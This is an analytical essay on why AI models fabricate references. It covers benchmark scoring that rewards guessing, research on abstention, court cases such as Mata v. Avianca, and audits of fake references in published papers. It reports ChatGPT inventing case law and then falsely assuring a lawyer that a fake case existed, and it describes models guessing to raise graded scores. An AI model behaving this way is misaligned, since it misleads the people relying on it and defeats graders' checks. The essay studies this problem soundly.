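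The *Nature* version tests the proposal on four leading models of early 2026, using a safeguard that asks the model twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard cut errors for all four but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when errors carried a penalty of 1. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. But stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than always abstaining.

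None of the ten benchmarks tests references, so this argument does not show that a habit of guessing at short factual questions carries over to requests for sources, though it may well do so.

### Can a model tell when to abstain?

Some theorists think hallucination is unavoidable however models are scored. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove that every model on any list must answer at least one question wrongly. They define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, do the same for the second model and the second question, and continue down the list. The proof holds only for a set of correct answers built to defeat those models, and its definition would count "I don't know" as a hallucination too. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, says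 that accuracy will never reach 100% but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply to that claim in *Incentives or Ontology?*. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has to produce a next word, and they argue that it has no internal record of what it knows. If so, rewards could change the style of its answers but not teach it when to abstain. They favour an outside system that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail, and they report that such a system prevented every false answer in their tests.

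The point about always producing a next word is weak, since "I don't know" is also a string of words, and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn it as a pattern. Researchers can measure whether a model has the information to use it at the right moment. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters leaned towards answering and towards abstaining, just before they wrote their first word. On average, this comparison ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time, against 50% expected by chance.

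The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small add-on that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the models' internal signals was right about whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often, so the models had information useful for abstaining that they did not use. But the unanswerable questions either had no settled answer or came with a text that lacked it, and noticing this is probably easier than noticing that a half-remembered title blends two real ones. Ackermann and Emanuilov's remedy is also unusually practical for references, because a database lookup is the kind of outside check they want.

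### What free checking would and would not fix

The exam argument holds even when answers are easy to check. A benchmark comes with an answer key, so the grader checks every answer with almost no effort, and guessing still raises the expected score. The verification-cost hypothesis concerns a different problem, a rater who could find out the truth but doesn't, so fixing one problem does not fix the other.

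Take a reference that the assistant half remembers, with a 40% chance of being real. Suppose that a citation earns 1 point unless the grader finds that it is fake, in which case it earns 0. The assistant's better choice depends on both the checking and the credit for abstention:

| | Abstaining earns 0 | Abstaining earns 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader checks nothing | Cite (1 against 0) | Cite (1 against 0.75) |
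| Grader checks everything | Cite (0.4 against 0) | Abstain (0.4 against 0.75) |

Abstaining is the better choice only when the grader checks citations and gives credit for abstaining. If the grader checks only a share k of citations, the confidence above which citing is the better choice falls from t to 1 − (1 − t)/k. With a penalty of 3, this threshold is 75% when the grader checks every citation, 50% when the grader checks half, and zero when the grader checks a quarter, which is the break-even checking rate from the earlier example.

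A developer could separate the two explanations by making checking effortless for raters while giving no extra credit for abstaining. If the effort of checking is the main cause, fabricated citations should nearly disappear. If the grading is the main cause, the assistant should keep guessing wherever it has some chance of being right. Most of the remaining fakes should then be near misses, such as the right authors with a slightly wrong title, because a pure invention would score no higher than abstaining. The result would also depend on whether raters would prefer "I don't know" to a fake they had just caught. Many probably would, and that preference would penalize fabrication, so effortless checking might help a good deal by itself.

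The opposite experiment would reward abstention and leave the raters as they are. If raters check nothing, this should achieve little, because an unchecked citation would still score higher than admitting ignorance. Naboulsi notes that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes of hallucination but don't separate them by experiment.

Researchers have tried rewarding abstention on questions whose answers a program can judge. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B received a reward of 1 for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. The model had rarely abstained before, but after this training it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one set and 27.5% in another, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. It could have earned the maximum reward by abstaining every time.

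*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models moderate credit for abstaining can cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. But training under such a rule does not reliably produce the best strategy. Agarwal and colleagues' small programming model, for example, declined almost everything.

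Benchmark answers can be hard to check too. Language models help grade four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, and such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. On those tests, a bluff can earn full marks because the grader misses it, just as a hurried rater can miss a fake reference.

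## What court cases show about who checks

A lawyer filing a brief has far more reason to look up a citation than a rater comparing two answers. The lawyer can lose money, a client or a licence over a fake one, and the lawyer on the other side is paid to find such mistakes. Yet more than two thousand court decisions now describe fake citations that reached a court, which suggests that people do not always check even when the stakes are high and the lookup is easy.

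### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a metal serving cart that hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed court decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, by the trial judge, P. Kevin Castel, describes what Schwartz and his colleagues did next.

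Schwartz's firm worked mainly in New York state courts. It had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the big commercial case law databases, and its subscription to another service, Fastcase, gave it limited access to federal decisions. Schwartz tried Fastcase without success, then turned to ChatGPT. He had never used it before and thought it was a "super search engine".

His first prompt asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. He then typed "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and the chatbot, as Castel put it, "complied by making them up". One conversation proves little, but this one went as the instruction-following explanation predicts, with no fake cases until the user insisted on sources.

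Schwartz checked some of ChatGPT's cases and found two in Fastcase. He also knew of free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation. He searched for the full text of one case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. Castel could not tell whether this search came before the brief or only before a later filing, but either way Schwartz relied on the case in court knowing he had not found it.

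Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief on 1 March under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for flow and large grammatical errors but had looked up none of the authorities, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than twenty-five years and trusted him. He judged the brief by what he could see on the page, much as a hurried rater judges an answer.

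Avianca's lawyers were the only people to check properly. Within two weeks, they had checked whether the cited cases existed and whether they supported Mata's argument. In their five-page reply of 15 March, they said they could not locate most of the cases, named seven of the missing ones, and added that the few real ones did not support the argument. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but testified that he had still assumed ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get."

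The court's own search also failed, and on 11 and 12 April Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got a week's delay by falsely saying he was on vacation. On 25 April he filed copies or excerpts of eight of them, six of which ChatGPT had invented. Anyone who read a page or two of *Varghese* would have seen that it was fake. It begins as Susan Varghese's wrongful death claim and becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz had put the exhibits together, carried the affidavit to an office twenty feet away and watched LoDuca sign it.

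Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In his first affidavit, he implied that this answer had misled him before he filed. In a later declaration, he said he had asked only in May, when Castel was already threatening sanctions and he suspected the case was fake. Castel treated the changed account as a sign of bad faith. Whenever Schwartz asked, the answer was worthless, because it came from the program that had made up the case, and that program had no access to either database. ChatGPT also falsely assured Tay that the fabricated Williamson paper was real.

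Schwartz admitted the truth on 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's reply. On 22 June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion. He wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had owned up soon after the reply. Avianca's lawyers did not ask for their costs. Even the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their brief before noticing the mistake.

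The cost of checking explains only the start of this case. A firm with a Westlaw account might never have needed ChatGPT, but once Schwartz had the citations, he did a free lookup and misread the result. In the checking condition, q × S > c, the relevant chance q is the checker's own estimate. If Schwartz thought that ChatGPT could not invent a case, his q was zero, and neither an easier lookup nor a heavier fine would have given him a reason to check. Castel did not accept that Schwartz still believed this in May, after a failed search, a reply listing missing cases and two court orders. From mid-March on, the case is better evidence about concealment than about checking.

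### How many, and who filed them

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has kept a list called *AI Hallucination Cases* since April 2025. It covers rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was only alleged. The list had 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,352 by April 2026 and 1,522 by the end of May. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 when it downloaded the list in October. The newest figure is 2,334, which Robert reported on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

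The total keeps growing, but more slowly. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools, but part of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. If Robert's figures go by the date of the decision, 944 of the 2,334 decisions come from before 2026. Charlotin knew of only 712 at the end of December, so he must have found more than 200 of them later, and he will presumably find more from this autumn too. Still, he would have to find very many to turn the last quarter's fall into a rise.

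Most of the people caught have no lawyer. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. People without a lawyer probably check less, since they may not know how to look up a case and have no database subscription. They are also easier to catch, because someone suing a bank or an employer alone usually faces a lawyer who will look up the citations.

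The newest 50 entries in Charlotin's list at the end of May cover eleven days. A single entry can list several errors.

| Who relied on the material | Entries | Something fabricated | Source misrepresented | False quotation | Money penalty so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented person | 30 | 26 | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Lawyer | 20 | 16 | 13 | 6 | 2 |

Fabricated material, mostly invented decisions, turns up in 42 of the 50 entries. This could mean that assistants invent sources more often than they misuse real ones, or that judges find inventions more easily. Thirty-six entries involve a misrepresented or misquoted source, and in all but six of those the court also found something fabricated. This overlap suggests that judges do find inventions more easily, and that a missing case makes the reader suspicious enough to open the others, which might otherwise go unchecked. The overlap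 may also arise because careless filings contain every sort of error.

Burton analysed 342 American cases up to October 2025 in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* and found invented cases or citations in 91% of them. The share was lower in the May sample, but the difference and the sample are both too small to show a trend. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, does see a trend. It remarked in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law, as quoted in Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026). Searching for a case name would not expose these errors.

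### Small firms and the reasons they give

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn examined the 114 American cases involving lawyers that Charlotin had listed by early October 2025. The lawyers came from 129 firms and government offices. Half of these were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Two firms had more than a thousand lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 of the court records named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

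Pfefferkorn's figures fit the economics of checking, but they don't show that small firms check less. A solo lawyer pays for the database alone, has no colleague to read the draft, and loses billable hours to every lookup. But Pfefferkorn says small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would make up a large part of any list of lawyers' mistakes. A fair comparison would require knowing how many briefs small firms file and how many of those they write with AI. Large firms may produce just as many fabricated citations in their drafts but have junior lawyers who remove them.

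Lawyers caught filing fabricated citations often have to explain themselves in writing. *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, published by 404 Media, draws on court records from dozens of cases. The lawyers most often blamed a human assistant, and three of them had trusted someone who relied on software. A Florida lawyer working unpaid on an appeal hired a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief, then read it and filed it without checking the authorities. A Texas lawyer who still uses a dictation phone relied on a law clerk, and a recently widowed New York lawyer relied on a clerk who had used Google.

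Several lawyers who sign the same brief may check it less than one lawyer working alone would, because each can assume that another has checked it. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a patent case in Kansas, District Judge Julie Robinson found that five lawyers had broken the federal rule that requires a reasonable inquiry before signing. According to FindLaw, nobody had checked the citations. One of the five was not sanctioned and another paid $1,000, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*.

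Other explanations amount to a low estimate of q. AI had made up nearly all the legal quotations in one California lawyer's opening brief, and he said he had not known that it invents legal sources. Belanger (2025) reports in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted for using AI* that he asked ChatGPT to improve his briefs and then had other AI programs check them for errors. He never read the improved versions, and it cost him $10,000. A lawyer in Washington had used the AI search in Lexis for months without trouble and so ignored its warning to double-check. This matches Huang and colleagues' model, which predicts that a tool with a good record gets less scrutiny.

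Other lawyers described what made checking difficult, and the obstacle was sometimes minor. An Alabama lawyer was drafting on a laptop at a relative's hospital bedside. The state bar gave him free use of Fastcase, but opening it meant switching windows with a touchpad, which he found "tedious", and an AI plug-in was already in the sidebar of his word processor. The judge fined him $5,000, and he has appealed. An Iowa lawyer could not log in to Westlaw. An Indiana lawyer had three days to file and gave the job to a paralegal. Lawyers in Michigan were assembling 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline when, they said, the internet went down.

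These statements deserve some suspicion because the lawyers wrote them for judges who were about to decide their punishment. Illness, grief and overwork earn more sympathy than admitting they thought nobody would check. Belanger describes a New York lawyer who first admitted using Microsoft's Copilot, then blamed malware, then returned to the Copilot explanation after lunch. The accounts are fairly reliable evidence that the citations went unchecked, but much weaker evidence of why.

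### Fakes that got past the next reader

Some judges, the last people who might catch a fake citation, have missed one. In 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge handling disputes in a California case, found a brief's authorities persuasive and almost put them in an order before discovering that some did not exist. The firms responsible had to pay $31,100, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025). In Georgia, a trial judge sided with a party who had apparently relied on fake cases, and an appeals panel vacated the order, as Belanger (2025) recounts in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. In May 2026 a California appeals court reversed a judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras*, which Charlotin lists under both "Lawyer" and "Judge".

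Some people do not realise that they are using a chat assistant. In November 2026 two High Court judges in London criticised a senior prosecutor who had cited a precedent that did not exist. The reference seems to have come from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Someone who believes they are reading search results thinks they have already looked the case up.

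Buying a specialist product does not remove the need to check either. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the owner of Westlaw, and the federal appeals court warned that the risk remains with tools from trusted legal suppliers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests in which such research tools gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time.

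Ignorance is hardest to accept as an explanation when the lawyers had already been caught. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York mortgage appeal in which the opposing lawyer pointed out that six cases in the opening brief did not exist. The lawyer who had cited them called them formatting errors and cited more fake cases, then admitted "a serious error" in a reply that contained still more, bringing the total to 23. Masnick (2026) reports in *ai hallucinations* that in June 2026 lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing fake cases and filed a corrected brief that also contained fake cases. For these lawyers q could hardly have been low, and S was at its highest. They may have used the same tool to make the corrections, or they may have doubted only the citations that someone had named.

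### What a skipped check costs

Fines for fake citations have mostly been small. Belanger found that $1,000 was the most common amount in 23 cases where courts had punished lawyers. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. Those figures mix fines with awards of the other side's costs.

A lawyer who charges $400 an hour and takes four minutes to look up each citation would spend 80 minutes, or about $533 of billable time, checking that the cases in a twenty-citation brief exist. Going by Vaquill's count, a lawyer whom a court has caught has roughly a 27% chance of a money penalty, which at the median penalty gives an expected loss of about $810. On money alone, skipping the check saves money unless the chance of filing a fake citation and getting caught is above 66%.

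The result depends heavily on the cost of a lookup. A lawyer in one of Belanger's cases tried to limit what she owed her opponents by arguing that typing a citation into LexisNexis or Westlaw takes only "7.6 seconds, not hours". The judge, Nancy Miller, was unimpressed because the lawyer had not done those lookups herself. At that speed, checking twenty citations takes two and a half minutes, or $17, and saves money on average if the chance of getting caught with a fake is above about 2%. Someone with a subscription therefore has no economic excuse for not checking, though someone who must find each case on free websites might.

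Money is also the lesser part of the penalty. Vaquill counted professional sanctions in 116 of the 587 entries, about one in five. The Alabama lawyer's client dismissed him immediately. A few sums were far above the median, the largest being $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. A lawyer who weighed these risks would check the citations, but the lawyers in the records do not seem to have weighed them.

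A lawyer's penalty depends a good deal on how the lawyer responds once the fake citations are discovered. The judge in *Couvrette* found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they supported was a cover-up. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit imposed $2,500 and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have paid less. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Lnu v. Blanche* that June, when it fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them for six months. The Iowa lawyer with the login trouble could choose between a $150 fine and two hours of ethics training. Courts have good reasons to reward candour, but the practice means that lawyers who fail to check citations pay little if they confess quickly, while the heavy penalties fall on those who lie about it.

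District Judge Terry Moorer, who fined the Alabama lawyer, concluded that "basic reprimands and small fines are not sufficient to deter" fabricated citations. The rising count of lawyers caught citing fake cases does not prove him right, because more lawyers were using AI every month. In one survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), 96% of law students working at firms over the summer used AI there, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI use grows faster than the number of fakes, the fines, publicity or better tools may be working even as the total climbs.

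Courts have begun to make lawyers who file fake citations pay the opponents who check them. Bloomberg Law reports that opposing lawyers now ask for the cost of contesting a brief full of AI errors, and that in Illinois a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. A Florida lawyer had to pay more than $85,000 after asking to pay less than a quarter of what his opponents claimed. Avianca's lawyers had not asked for any payment, because their case came three months after the first brief of this kind, when there was no precedent for asking.

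At $400 an hour, the $59,500 awarded covers about 149 hours of work. Little of that time can have gone to searching for the cases, since looking up twenty takes about an hour. The rest presumably went to writing to the other side, preparing motions and arguing about what the court should do. Checking the citations would have cost the careless firm $533, and its failure to do so cost its opponents more than a hundred times as much.

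Fee awards also give the opposing side a financial reason to look for fake citations, which a fine paid to the court does not. In the inspection game, rewarding the inspector reduces the share of fakes, but punishing the offender does not. Real litigation is more complicated than the game, and a lawyer defending a large claim would check the citations anyway. The difference between awards and fines should be greatest in small disputes, where an hour of checking may cost more than the disputed point is worth.

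### The filings nobody caught

These figures count only the fakes that somebody noticed and a judge then wrote about. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented American cases with some 40 million filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, presents this as reassuring, and Charlotin also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. But most of the 40 million probably involved no legal argument, let alone one that an assistant drafted. Nobody knows how many filings were written with help from AI, so the fraction of those that contain a fake is also unknown.

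The numerator is uncertain too. The Wilner and Georgia cases were discovered only because someone looked again. A Hawaii lawyer whose $100 fine made the local news told 404 Media that other lawyers there had been sanctioned without anyone noticing, because the orders are hard to find "unless you know what to search for." Charlotin's coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Reporters at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a $21 million dispute between Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling.

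Fake citations are also unusually likely to be caught in litigation, because each side pays someone to attack the other's brief. No opponent reads the citations in an undefended case or in a letter of advice that never reaches a court.

None of these records covers the raters whose choices trained the assistants. Lawyers skipped a free lookup even with their licences at stake, but that doesn't show that raters, who are paid by the task, skipped it too. Raters have less to lose, but their job is to judge the answer, whereas many of the lawyers thought they were using a search engine and saw nothing to judge. The question could be settled by a log of what raters opened before they chose, which only the developers could have kept.

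## Audits of references in published papers

Court filings are read by opposing lawyers, who are paid to find faults such as fake references, but scientific papers are reviewed by volunteers, who judge whether the work is sound. Learning how many fake references get past these reviewers requires counting them in published papers.

Zhao and colleagues released the largest count in May 2026. It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 onwards. Most of the papers are preprints, which authors post online before peer review: 1.47 million from arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), 262,000 from bioRxiv (biology) and 422,000 from SSRN (social science and law). The other 375,000 are a random tenth of the recent articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journals.

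### How the largest audit works

A real reference may be missing from databases because it is a report from a small publisher, or because software garbled its title while reading the paper. Zhao and colleagues therefore searched in stages. They looked up each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research, and matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched, and a second attempt at reading the titles cut this to 1.54%. They searched for the remaining references in Google Scholar.

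They estimated how many of the remaining references were fake without trying to decide which ones. The unmatched share stayed roughly level until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, then climbed. They took the earlier level as the rate of ordinary failures and counted only the excess as fabricated. Epidemiologists estimate heatwave deaths in much the same way, by subtracting the deaths expected anyway.

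| Archive | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Fabricated references that month | Rise in share of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Rise in share of papers with half or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.10 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.17 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

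They estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four archives for 2025. The monthly data stop in August, so they assume the trend continued to December. The total also depends heavily on PubMed Central, which supplies nearly two thirds of the August figure. The sample from that archive has only around 280,000 references a month, and 0.27% of those is fewer than 800, so the 8,140 must be the sample's result scaled up about tenfold.

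The last two columns of the table show that, in three of the archives, nearly all the growth came from papers with a small share of unmatched references among many good ones, so a few careless authors can't be producing most of the fakes. SSRN is a partial exception, since papers with at least half their references unmatched became noticeably more common there.

Language models are the most likely cause of the increase. Across arXiv subfields, the fabrication rate rises with the estimated use of AI in writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds across individual papers. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT came out. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led a separate audit of medical papers, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the delay reflects the 100 to 200 days a biomedical paper takes to go from submission to publication. That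 cannot explain the delay on arXiv, where papers appear before journal review. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that assistants only later gained the search and research features that compile whole reference lists.

This audit checks only titles, so it misses misused citations and real titles listed with the wrong authors. Its estimate is therefore probably too low. However, the estimate could be inflated if authors have begun citing more works that the databases miss, because the method relies on ordinary matching failures staying at their old rate.

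The rate also depends on how many references authors take from an assistant and how well they check them. Suppose authors take 10% of their references from an assistant, 20% of those are fake, and the authors catch four fakes in five. Then 0.4% of published references are fake, about the arXiv rate. If the assistant invented only 5% of its references, but authors took 40% of theirs from it and checked as before, the result would still be 0.4%. So published fakes could have risen even if assistants improved. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured rates between 14% and 95% in the output of 13 models, before any author had checked it.

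### Other counts

Topaz and his colleagues checked 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. One paper in 277 contained a fabricated reference in those seven weeks, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

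These numbers are much lower than those in the larger audit. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means nearly 1,400 fakes per 10,000 papers, about 27 times what Topaz's team found a few months later. The main reason is probably that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number the index gives each article, so the audit excluded any fake without one. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) adds that the team estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fake (91%) but not how many fakes the system missed. The team's count is a poor guide to the scale of the problem, but it is good evidence that the growth continued into 2026.

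Review articles had 16.7 fake references per 10,000 papers, and other articles had 10.6. Topaz notes that people writing reviews are especially likely to want an assistant's help sorting the literature. But reviews also have longer reference lists, which could explain the entire difference.

Audits of computing conferences are smaller, and people checked each suspicious reference by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared four supercomputing conferences before and after ChatGPT. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 fabricated references that GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, had found at the AI conference NeurIPS. Xu and colleagues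 covered eight conferences on AI and computer security.

| Conferences | Year | Papers with at least one fabricated or untraceable reference | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL, EMNLP | 2024 | 20 of 7,236 (0.3%) | Sakai and colleagues |
| ACL, NAACL, EMNLP | 2025 | 275 of 10,606 (2.6%) | Sakai and colleagues |
| Four supercomputing conferences | 2021 | None | Bienz and colleagues |
| Four supercomputing conferences | 2025 | 13 of 353 (3.7%) | Bienz and colleagues |
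| NeurIPS | 2025 | 53 of 4,841 (1.1%) | Ansari |
| Eight AI and security conferences | 2020–2024 | 0.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| Eight AI and security conferences | 2025 | 1.6% | Xu and colleagues |

The percentages are not comparable across rows, because each team used different criteria. Bienz and colleagues count a reference with a thoroughly reworded title, which a more lenient checker would trace to the real paper. The audits all show an increase, though, including a newer one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a conference on teaching computing, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The 0.9% for 2020 to 2024 shows that authors cited untraceable works before assistants could invent them.

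In these audits, too, most affected papers have one or two fabricated references. This was true of 49 of the 53 NeurIPS papers, though another had 13, and of 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers in Topaz's audit.

### Past every checker

If an assistant adds an invented reference to a draft, the author is best placed to catch it, since anyone who cites a paper has presumably meant to read it. But in a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% admitted pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

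Fabricated references appear more often in papers by less experienced authors. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing fabricated references with similar papers from the same field and month. Last authors on the papers with fabricated references had 62% fewer earlier publications on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. On SSRN, 51% of them had published nothing before. Newcomers' weaker knowledge of the literature could explain this, but so could heavier use of assistants, and the comparison cannot separate the two. By 2025 these authors were publishing nearly as much as the others, so a growing share of new papers comes from the people most likely to include fabricated references.

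Researchers who know that chatbots invent references can still miss a fake one. Topaz started his audit after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew about the problem and checked all of his references, but a journal editor queried one that turned out to be fake. A later round of polishing may have added it after he had checked.

*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes two Israeli researchers who probably began with real sources. They had the PubMed numbers of the papers they wanted to cite and asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn the numbers into formatted references, but did not check the result. Most of the dozen or so references it produced appear in no public database. *PNAS* published the commentary containing them in September 2025 and retracted it the following July. Typing any of the numbers into PubMed would have brought up the real paper in seconds.

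Co-authors could also notice fabricated references. Fabrication rates fall sharply as teams get bigger, which suggests that extra readers help, though large teams may also rely less on assistants. In *Lexos*, by contrast, five lawyers signed a brief that none of them had checked.

Moderators at arXiv look at papers before they appear. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in such manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators were turning away weak papers, which contain more fabricated references, rather than checking for fabrication. An estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references still got through moderation.

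Three to five peer reviewers read each NeurIPS paper, and they are experts on the kind of software that invents references. They still passed 100 fakes, including one credited to "Firstname Lastname and Others". The fakes may have passed simply because reviewers don't check references. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they do not check them thoroughly. Ansari says the fakes were hard to spot because each combined several kinds of error, but the coding scheme gave every fake both a primary and a secondary label, so every fake was bound to show more than one kind.

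Some fabricated references look convincing. Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented title carries the name of a real researcher, that researcher has on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. A reviewer who sees a famous name on a plausible title has little reason to doubt it.

Journals do not remove many fakes either. The same team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The true figure may be a little lower if the 85.3% includes obscure real works, which editors had no reason to delete. The most influential tenth of journals have markedly fewer fakes and the least influential tenth markedly more, but among the rest, the rate has no clear relation to influence.

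Readers are the last people who can catch a fake reference, and they rarely get one removed. When Topaz's team finished its audit, publishers had corrected or retracted about 45 of the affected papers and taken no action on the other 98.4%. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint. One of the papers left uncorrected, on a kind of urinary surgery, had 18 fakes among the 30 references that the team checked. Some of those fakes now appear in other articles, including systematic reviews that inform medical care, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit.

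Even when a reader reports a fake, the journal may not retract the paper. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want journals to retract any paper with a fabricated reference, partly to make authors more careful. Retraction Watch reports that David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, would retract only when the reference matters to the results, and Topaz agrees with him. Retracting only in those cases is fairer to the science but leaves authors with less to fear, since most fakes appear alone or in pairs among dozens of real references.

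### Cheap for each person and nobody's job

Any of these people could have found the fake. A lookup takes a few minutes, but everyone except the author gains very little from doing it. If a reviewer spends twenty minutes looking up five of a paper's 40 references, and one paper in a hundred contains a single fake, the chance of catching one is 1 in 800. At that rate, reviewers as a group would spend about 270 hours for each fake they found, and they get no credit for finding it. Thorough checking takes even longer. Sixteen members of the *GhostCite* team took about a month to check 2,530 references that their software had flagged.

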